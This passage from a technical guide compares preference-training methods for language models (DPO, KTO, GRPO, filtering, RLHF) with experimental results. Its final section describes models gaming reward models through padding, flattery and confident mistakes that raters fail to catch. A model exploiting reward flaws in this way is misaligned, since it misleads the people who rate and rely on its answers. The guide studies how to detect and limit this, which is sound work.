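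In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar texts prevented the drop and raised refusals above their original rate. The SFT term also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more. DPO worked without displacement on a separate set of answers written by a varied group of models and labelled by people. Switching to IPO did not prevent displacement.

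None of this stops the model from getting worse on prompts the reference model already handled well. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO, IPO and similar losses cannot improve the model on prompts the reference model handled poorly without moving it away from the ideal on prompts the reference model handled well. The proof works for any ideal that leaves some randomness in the model's outputs, such as a model that produces outputs in proportion to people's preferences.

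For example, suppose 60% of readers prefer a short answer, 40% prefer a detailed one, and the model already writes them in those proportions. The reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If β is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a short answer by *e*^4.05, or about 58, so the model writes short answers 99% of the time. RLHF with the same β has the same solution. A developer who wants to keep both styles needs a much larger β, a different loss such as the one Hu and colleagues propose, or prompts that state which style the user wants.

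### Single ratings instead of pairs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely yield pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single ratings directly. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and typically feel losses more strongly.

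KTO applies this to the log ratio *r* = log(*p*_θ/*p*_ref) of a rated text. The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, which is the average log ratio of the texts that the current model writes. The loss for each rating is

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a thumbs up}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\big] & \text{for a thumbs down}\end{cases}$$

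where λ_D and λ_U set how much the desirable and undesirable examples count. Suppose β is 0.1, *z*₀ is 1 and both weights are 1. An approved text whose log probability has risen by 5 has a loss of 0.40, and a rejected one whose log probability has fallen by 5 has a loss of 0.35. Both started at about 0.5.

The curve flattens in both directions, so a model trained with KTO learns little from texts that are far from the reference point, whether on the right or the wrong side. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Learning little from the examples that are furthest on the wrong side is useful if they are mostly rating mistakes, but a drawback if they are the hard cases that the model most needs to learn.

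Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when its data came from splitting DPO's pairs into single examples. They had expected KTO to need more data to make up for the weaker signal, since splitting a pair discards the information about which texts were compared. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, and it worked without SFT beforehand if the pretrained model was strong enough.

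In the toy example, KTO could use all 1,000 ratings (275 approvals and 725 rejections). Setting λ_D to 2.6 times λ_U would give the two groups about equal total weight. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also describes KTO as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad examples. But KTO cannot correct for who gives ratings, so users who mostly rate friendly goodbyes remain a problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best for every setting.

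### Which pairs teach the most

Many developers assume that the best pairs have a large gap in quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the size of the gap from the quality of the better text. They took five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

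| Better text | Worse text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the worse text in each pair moved the score by about 3 points when the better text was always the best answer, while changing the better text moved it by almost 11 when the worse text was always the worst answer. In a further experiment, raising the quality of the better texts while keeping the quality gap within pairs about the same added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same better texts added only about 1 point.

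A large gap may therefore seem to help mainly because pairs with a large gap tend to contain a better winner. Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason too. If the better and worse texts come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1 and the worse texts come from the reference model, this is π_w, so DPO trains the model to write like the better texts, as SFT on them would. Pan and colleagues prove a related result for small β. If the better texts stay fixed and the worse ones are always sampled from the current model, DPO is approximately SFT with a KL penalty. In their experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT on the best answers scored 35.8.

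That 35.8 is close to the 36.5 from ordinary DPO with the best and worst answers, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from the better texts alone. The worse texts seem to have helped more on other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DPO scored 62.2 and SFT scored 57.1. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, DPO scored 77.4 and SFT scored 74.1.

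These results seem hard to reconcile with SLiC-HF, which clearly beat SFT on the best drafts. The source of the texts probably explains much of the difference. Pan and colleagues used answers from various other models, so imitating the best of them could teach the model something new. Zhao and colleagues used the summariser's own drafts. The best of eight such drafts is often only slightly better than what the model would write anyway, so the losing drafts carry more of the information.

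*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two texts even if neither is good enough to imitate. It cites earlier work in which training on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other, improved results. Pan and colleagues' table partly fits this, since even low-quality winners doubled the score. But on a smaller dataset, weak pairs raised the AlpacaEval score only from 12.7 to 15.2 and lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

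It therefore makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to improve the better output in each pair first, for example by sampling more drafts or asking an expert to edit the best one. Finding the worst possible output to pair with it is rarely worth the effort. If good outputs are out of reach, pairs of weak texts with clear differences may still be useful, but the developer should do a small training run before buying many labels.

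## Choosing between supervised training and reinforcement learning

A developer with a set of judgments can stop at supervised training or go on to reinforcement learning. Published comparisons rarely show which is better, because the training setups they compare usually differ in several ways at once. For instance, Chain of Hindsight outperformed RLHF, but that result depended on how well the researchers had tuned PPO.

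### Three separate differences

Three differences matter most, and each can occur without the others:

- The model trains on a fixed set of texts, or on fresh outputs that it writes during training.
- Training ignores the outputs that people rejected, or makes use of them.
- The judgments train the model directly, or they first train a separate reward model.

| Method | Samples | Rejected outputs | Separate reward model |
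|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | Fixed | Dropped | Optional |
| Filtered fine-tuning, several rounds | Refreshed each round | Dropped | Usually |
| Quark | Refreshed each round | Kept, with a label | Yes |
| DPO | Fixed | Made less likely | No |
| Online DPO | Fresh | Made less likely | Usually |
| RLHF with PPO | Fresh | Made less likely | Yes |

Samples from the starting model also become outdated as training changes the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy only if the current model wrote the texts. The samples meet that definition at the first update and fit it less and less after that.

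The line between filtering and reinforcement learning is thinnest when the samples are fresh. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This kind of reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current model and raises the log probability of each in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for an approved output and 0 for a rejected one, this is SFT on the approved outputs. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore treats RAFT, one of the filtering methods from 2023, as a special case of REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind.

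Reinforcement learning usually subtracts the average reward, so that rejected outputs get a negative weight. This need not change the first training step. Suppose the toy model has one adjustable score for each of its four summaries. Of its 1,000 outputs, readers approved 275, including 50 of the 500 copies of the vague summary A. Under filtering, the 50 approvals of A push its score up by 50, but all 275 approvals together push it down by 275 × 0.50, because the probabilities must sum to one, for a net push of −87.5. Subtracting the average reward of 0.275 gives each approval a weight of 0.725 and each rejection a weight of −0.275. The push on A is then 50 × 0.725 − 450 × 0.275, which is also −87.5. The pushes on B, C and D are also the same under both methods.

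So the rejections add nothing on average when there are plenty of fresh samples, though they reduce noise when there are few. They matter more when the samples are fixed, because filtering can only pull the model towards the approved samples.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in several recent experiments, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. These weights are usually then divided by the spread of the group's rewards. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model solves a prompt half the time, 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers,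 but if it solves the prompt 5% or 95% of the time, only 34% do.

### The case for each side

Supervised training uses a finished dataset, so a developer can read the examples beforehand, remove bad ones and repeat the run. In reinforcement learning, the texts that shape the model appear only during training, so a fault in the reward can affect the model before anyone reads them.

Supervised training also needs less computing. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning, which involved running several large models. Alongside the summariser and its reference copy, they ran a reward model and a value function, each as large as the summariser. The value function is a network that predicts the reward of an unfinished text.

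That figure is a poor guide to how much compute training needs today. One controlled comparison from 2026, described below, used 253 GPU-hours (about ten and a half GPU-days) for all its runs together, although it trained only a small set of added parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model. Supervised losses are not always stable either. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by raising a small constant in the optimiser.

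The argument for reinforcement learning is that it trains the model on its own current outputs. The training therefore includes contexts that result from the model's own mistakes, and it provides new judgments as the model's outputs change. People could judge these outputs, but not thousands of them between updates, so a reward model scores them instead.

### Why both routes should lead to the same model

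Going through a reward model is odd because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, it cannot add information about what people want. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never create any. Sampling more outputs adds none either, since no person judges them.

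They turn this into a theorem. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes is called the policy. Every policy π also scores texts by their log probability, so a developer can train it on pairs as if it were a reward model. (DPO does this, with log probabilities measured against the reference model.) The theorem assumes that the reward models and policies a developer could train cover exactly the same scoring rules. The proof has two steps.

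1. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly both minimise the same classification loss on the same pairs, over the same set of scoring rules. They therefore find the same rule, *r*(*x*, *y*) = log π(*y*|*x*) for some policy π.
2. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the best balance of reward and variety. Its solution gives each text a probability proportional to *e* raised to the reward, which is

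$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)} = \pi(y\mid x)$$

So the second stage produces the same policy as direct training. If the best rule gives summary D a score of ln 0.35, both methods train the model to write D 35% of the time. RLHF and DPO also produce the same policy when the objective includes a reference model, as long as the network can represent the ideal policy. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, even if they cover a narrow range, but it assumes that both procedures find the exact optimum.

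### Reddit summaries with one optimiser

Swamy and colleagues then tested how far practice departs from this. They used the public Reddit comparisons and models from the open Pythia family with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every policy with DPO to avoid comparing two optimisers.

The offline version trained on the human pairs. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The researchers sampled the summaries only once, before training, so "online" here means a single batch from the starting policy.

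GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 test posts, and the online version had a clearly higher win rate after the same number of training steps. When the researchers trained on progressively smaller fractions of the human pairs, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same human choices. The theorem rules out such a gain, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice.

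### Six explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered six possible reasons for the gap.

The intuitive answer, that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, doesn't explain how they help. A reward model trained on the old samples labels the new ones, and in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything.

*Offline methods let the policy drift further from the reference model.* DPO controls this drift only through the texts in its dataset, and earlier work showed that this requires wider coverage. However, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap in earlier experiments. In these experiments, both versions also used the same form of regularisation.

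*Online training is an easier optimisation problem.* The researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for online DPO and the win rate hardly changed, which counts against this explanation. Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, as extra filled squares do in a Sudoku with only one solution, so more posts should have helped if the explanation were right.

*Reward models make better use of varied data.* The human pairs came from many different models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. Online DPO still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO.

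Reward models coped better than policies with unfamiliar texts when the researchers used them to pick the best of *N* summaries. But reward models were also more accurate on familiar texts, and the more accurate a scoring rule was on those texts, the better its picks were as *N* grew. This leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ at all.

*Judging is simpler to learn than writing.* Swamy and colleagues favour this explanation. Computer scientists have long suspected that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A rule for judging the summaries in the toy example might need to check little more than whether the week is right and the question is included. A policy that follows the same rule has to give a suitable probability to every next word after every possible beginning. If neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less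 data, a good reward model will take less data to learn than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are ideal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs without following any sensible rule.

This explanation is consistent with the theorem. The two sets of scoring rules may well be the same size, but training searches them differently. The explanation is supported by evidence that judging these summaries seems to be simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

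In the test of varied data, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point when GPT-4o had judged the SFT model's own summaries. A reward model added little in that first round because the judge had already labelled the kind of text the policy was likely to write. A developer who shows raters the current model's outputs may therefore get much of the first round's benefit from offline DPO alone.

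### Two attempts to remove the gap

If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, using GPT-4o to supply the preferences. A round of online DPO raised the win rate by at most about one point.

They also made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know that reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it to get the highest reward. Online DPO brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

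Both results came out as predicted, which gives the hypothesis some support, but other explanations predict them too. A post has few sensible two-word summaries, so a fixed set of pairs probably covers most of them. A reward model that never sees the reference can hardly estimate ROUGE-L, so it would be a poor guide however complex the task was. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should disappear with enough human data, but the gap showed no sign of shrinking at the sizes tested. The researchers take this to mean that the available data is far too small.

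### Fresh and fixed samples at equal drift

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the first explanation. It used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, for both online and offline training, and compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled all the pairs and judged the results in place of human raters. The policies and the model that supplied the reward signal for online training each had 770 million parameters.

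On four public datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached higher peak performance. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of the order of the training data. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them with the same loss. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. When the same pairs were in random order, most of the advantage of online training disappeared on every dataset except chat. Shuffling them slightly did no harm. This suggests that online training helped because the policy trained on each text at about the time when it would have written it.

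Using better texts did not make up for the lack of fresh ones. When both texts in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. The best datasets in this experiment had at least one text in each pair from the SFT model. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the quality of the better text mattered most. The two studies differ in models, tasks and losses, but one likely reason for the different results is that both texts from the trained policy were good and unlike what the SFT model would write. The pairs would then offer little contrast and little training on the kind of text the SFT model produces.

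Offline policies were also better at telling good texts from bad, classifying 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly. Online policies classified fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better texts, so accuracy on such pairs is a bad way to choose between trained models.

The gap also does not depend on making the worse text less likely. Tang and colleagues ran plain SFT on the better text in each pair, and training on fresh samples still did better on two of three tasks. With SFT, however, the shuffled pairs worked as well as the online run. Filtering seems to depend more on good coverage of what the policy might write than on the right order. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

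### How often to refresh the samples

Fully online training has to stop for new samples at every update. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested whether it could do so less often. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs of its own answers, always using the same loss, and changed only how many updates passed before the latest version of the model took over the writing. For 1,000 prompts from real chats, a separate reward model chose the best and worst answers. For maths, a program checked the result. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

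| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, samples from the starting model only | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | unstable | unstable | 58.9 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 58.5 | 49.8 | not tested |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
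| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Refreshing every ten updates gave nearly the whole benefit on AlpacaEval but less than half on Arena-Hard. The maths scores hardly depended on the interval, as long as there was some refreshing. Many machines can generate answers in parallel between refreshes, which saves the most time with large models.

The second row of the table is close to what Swamy and colleagues called online, since it uses one batch of the starting model's texts, labeled by a reward model. Together, the two studies suggest that training on the model's own texts instead of other models' texts improves the first round, and that later refreshes add further gains. Replacing DPO with GRPO makes little consistent difference by comparison.

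The benchmarks adjust for some effects of length and style, but a language model still judged the answers. Answers to chat prompts also grew longer during training because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. Training on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on a mixture of chat and maths prompts raised it to 57.3 and kept the gains in chat.

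### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

A reward model can also improve output without training the policy further. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions from Reddit by searching the web through a text-based browser and quoting its sources. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. They then used the same reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and, separately, as the reward for PPO.

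People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-64 was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-N might have an advantage over PPO. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which ones were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs of the imitation model and of best-of-N, so PPO may have been more likely to produce answers that it scored too highly. PPO also made the answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. Both PPO and the imitation model needed tuning, and adjusting the imitation model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of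 the initial gap between the two.

The two methods don't use equal compute, since best-of-64 runs 64 searches for every question a user asks, while PPO does its extra computation once, during training. The comparison still shows that a disappointing reinforcement learning run doesn't necessarily mean the judgments were poor. Running best-of-N on a few hundred prompts is a quick way to find out how much the reward model can improve answers.

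### Filtering and GRPO on the same prompts

The most careful recent comparison, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), concerns filtering. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting puzzles. A puzzle might be to take the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, multiply each by 3 and find the sum. A program checks the answer.

Filtering sampled 192 answers per prompt from the starting model, once, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO sampled from the current model at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry committed to the main hypotheses before training and tried nine settings for filtering on each set of prompts but only one for GRPO, so that poor tuning could not explain a win for GRPO. The central test used 73 prompts that the starting model solved sometimes but not always:

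| Training | Correct on 300 test puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Filtering, one round | 66.9% |
| Filtering, three rounds with new samples | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Resampling twice closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between filtering and GRPO, about 30%. That share is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift the score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO also drew more samples in this test, but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of prompts with equal numbers of samples.

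Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles, and filtering missed it because few of the answers it kept were for those puzzles. In a set of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, 34 were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. Over 92% of the training examples were therefore for puzzles the model could already solve fairly often. GRPO draws eight answers whenever a prompt comes up and stops learning from the prompt once all eight are right. The share of its groups on the mixed prompts with identical rewards rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% by the end, so training shifted toward prompts whose answers still received different rewards.

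Chaudhry notes that capping the number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not test this. Removing prompts that the model always or never solved did not help filtering. The remaining 70% of the gap could come from learning from wrong answers, from 300 refreshes instead of three, or from a higher learning rate.

GRPO made the model more reliable on a single attempt, but did not teach it to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before. Given 64 attempts at each of the first 100 test puzzles, the starting model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Best-of-N can also improve reliability if a good judge is available.

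Other studies found hardly any gap. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. The paper attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose answers are all wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated filtered fine-tuning. In its experiments on school maths and number puzzles, a version of filtered fine-tuning that also uses wrong answers performed about as well as GRPO.

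These results are compatible with Chaudhry's because the experiments used different forms of filtered fine-tuning. In both 2025 papers, the filtered methods sampled from the current model at every iteration, and the RAFT experiments drew on about 860,000 prompts. Chaudhry's version, which lagged far behind, used stale samples from at most 100 prompts.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to writing, because a machine could check every answer in these three studies. Those checks are fast and nearly always right. If people took one minute per verdict, the 19,200 verdicts that GRPO used in each of Chaudhry's runs would take 320 hours. A reward model could replace them, but it makes mistakes, and the language model could learn to exploit them over 300 steps of GRPO. The gap between filtering and reinforcement learning could therefore be smaller for summaries or stories than for puzzles,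 but nobody seems to have tested this as carefully with human judgments.

### Which method to try

The evidence for refreshing the samples is stronger than the evidence for any particular algorithm. In the table below, a small budget is enough for a few fine-tuning jobs but not for a loop that keeps sampling and scoring. The recommendations also draw on the experiments in earlier sections. If a developer's own small trial contradicts a recommendation, the trial's results should take precedence.

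| Judgments | Strength of the model | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Good outputs are very rare | SFT on demonstrations | The same, then judgments of the new model's outputs |
| Ratings of its own outputs | Some outputs are good | Two or three rounds of filtering, with a cap per prompt | A reward model, then refreshed DPO or reinforcement learning |
| Ratings, mostly negative | Some outputs are good | KTO | The same as for other ratings |
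| Pairs of its own outputs | Most outputs are acceptable | DPO, with an SFT term if good texts become less likely | A reward model and DPO refreshed every few updates |
| Pairs of other models' outputs | Weaker than those models | SFT on the better texts, then DPO | A reward model that ranks the model's own outputs |
| Written criticism | Can act on a comment | SFT on refinements | Self-distillation, or new comments on new drafts |
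| Verdicts from a program | Some answers are right | Filtering with fresh samples each round | Reinforcement learning |

If raters can judge a second batch, the cheapest way to improve the newly trained model is often to collect their judgments on its outputs and repeat the same supervised method. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when the reward model has passed a best-of-N test, generating several drafts per request is impractical, and someone has time to monitor the training runs.

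### What developers offer and use in 2026

Developers no longer have to write the training code for either approach themselves. The TRL library has a ready-made setting for DPO plus an SFT term, as well as trainers for online DPO and GRPO. Chaudhry used the GRPO trainer for the 2026 experiments. Switching from fixed to fresh samples now takes much less programming than it did in 2020, but training on fresh samples still takes more computing.

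Large developers rarely choose one method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a shift from simple instruction tuning to pipelines that combine supervised examples, preference optimisation, online reinforcement learning, feedback from automatic checkers and, at later stages, transfer from teacher models. They explain that developers combine these methods because text from outside can introduce behaviour the model would hardly ever produce by itself, while the model's own samples show the mistakes it actually makes. Later supervised stages can transfer the result to another model.

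A growing share of smaller projects also used SFT and reinforcement learning together, according to Jiang and colleagues' survey of applied work from 2023 to 2025, which included question answering.

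## How the training goes wrong and how to check it

Whichever method a developer picks, the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings from people or from a reward model that imitates them. Good writing usually gets high ratings, but so do padding, flattery and confident mistakes. Developers can detect padding by counting words, and over-optimisation by plotting human ratings against reward scores. Flattery is harder to catch because people tend to like it, and convincing mistakes may go unnoticed because the raters believe them.

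### Longer answers

The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained with RLHF wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and raters tended to prefer longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, the difference in length explains about a third of the RLHF model's advantage over the supervised model.

Their reward model contributed to this. Its main fault was that it undervalued edits that shortened a summary. The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits, then compared the reward model's preferences with those of other people. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When an edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the model.

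The smaller reward model also often rewarded pointless questions. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, while the larger model did so about 26% of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs in the summary.

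A length-controlled win rate estimates how often raters would prefer a model's output if both texts had the same length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, which for two models amounts to

$$P(\text{new model preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\ln\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

Here *L* is the length of each text, *b* measures how strongly raters favour length, and *a* is the new model's advantage at equal length. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.62 and *b* = 1. If the new model's summaries are 25% longer, it wins 70% of the time. If the lengths are equal, the second term is zero and the win rate falls to 65%. The study's adjustment was about this large.

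Length also explains most of the lead that the opening sentences of news articles had over the reference summaries. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and at equal length their estimated lead shrinks from 0.69 points to 0.14.

Adjusting for length can also go too far. Including the woman's question to her boss makes a summary longer but also better, and the adjustment can discount that improvement. It therefore makes sense to report win rates with and without the adjustment, and to tell raters the desired length before they start.

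### When a higher score means worse text

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model by training a series of summarisers to optimise it increasingly strongly. Raters compared each summariser's output with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, human preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

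Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true quality. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true quality followed these curves:

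$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects the damage from the reward model's errors. This β is separate from the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's formula using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

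As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25:

| Drafts per prompt | KL divergence | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The fall in quality requires reward model errors that grow as the text becomes unusual. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep raising the score long after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not produce the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A text that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Choosing texts with higher scores still improves quality on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

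More judgments and larger reward models reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it didn't improve quality at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

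The experiment covers only a reward model's failure to predict its labels. If the people who provide the labels make the same mistake every time, even a reward model that predicts those labels perfectly will reward the mistake.

### Filtering and DPO over-optimise too

Filtered fine-tuning can imitate best-of-*N*, so the best-of-*N* curve should apply to it too. The evidence is indirect, because Gao and colleagues did not fine-tune on the winning drafts. One round with 10 to 30 drafts should usually be safe, because the trained model stays close to the starting model. The danger comes from many rounds against the same reward model, or from a poor reward model, whose curve peaks early. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes selecting among the drafts more pessimistically, without changing the reward model.

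Filtering on direct human ratings leaves no reward model to exploit, but repeated rounds of filtering and training magnify the raters' mistakes as well as small differences in taste.

DPO has no separate reward model either, yet it over-optimises in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven limits on drift, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit was loose, models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

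Preference pairs give no information about most of the texts a model could write. Suppose one rater prefers summary A to summary B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The loss is therefore the same whether the model keeps writing both summaries or makes both a million times less likely and writes something that nobody has judged. For the same reason, preferred texts can become less likely during training.

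Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relation to the win rate, so a developer who uses DPO should save several versions during the first pass and have people compare their outputs. Penalising length improved win rates at equal length, but quality still rose and then fell, and the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one when the limit on drift was tight. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a remedy with a mathematical guarantee.

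### New judgments in every round

Another remedy is to collect new judgments as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and each has a new reward model with the same α and β, the total quality is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d) + \beta\, d\ln k$$

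The last term is the gain from splitting the training into rounds. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × β*d*, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 × β*d*.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. In each round, they used another large reward model instead of people to label new outputs for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation decreased each round but remained after the fourth, and for most versions the gains levelled off after the third.

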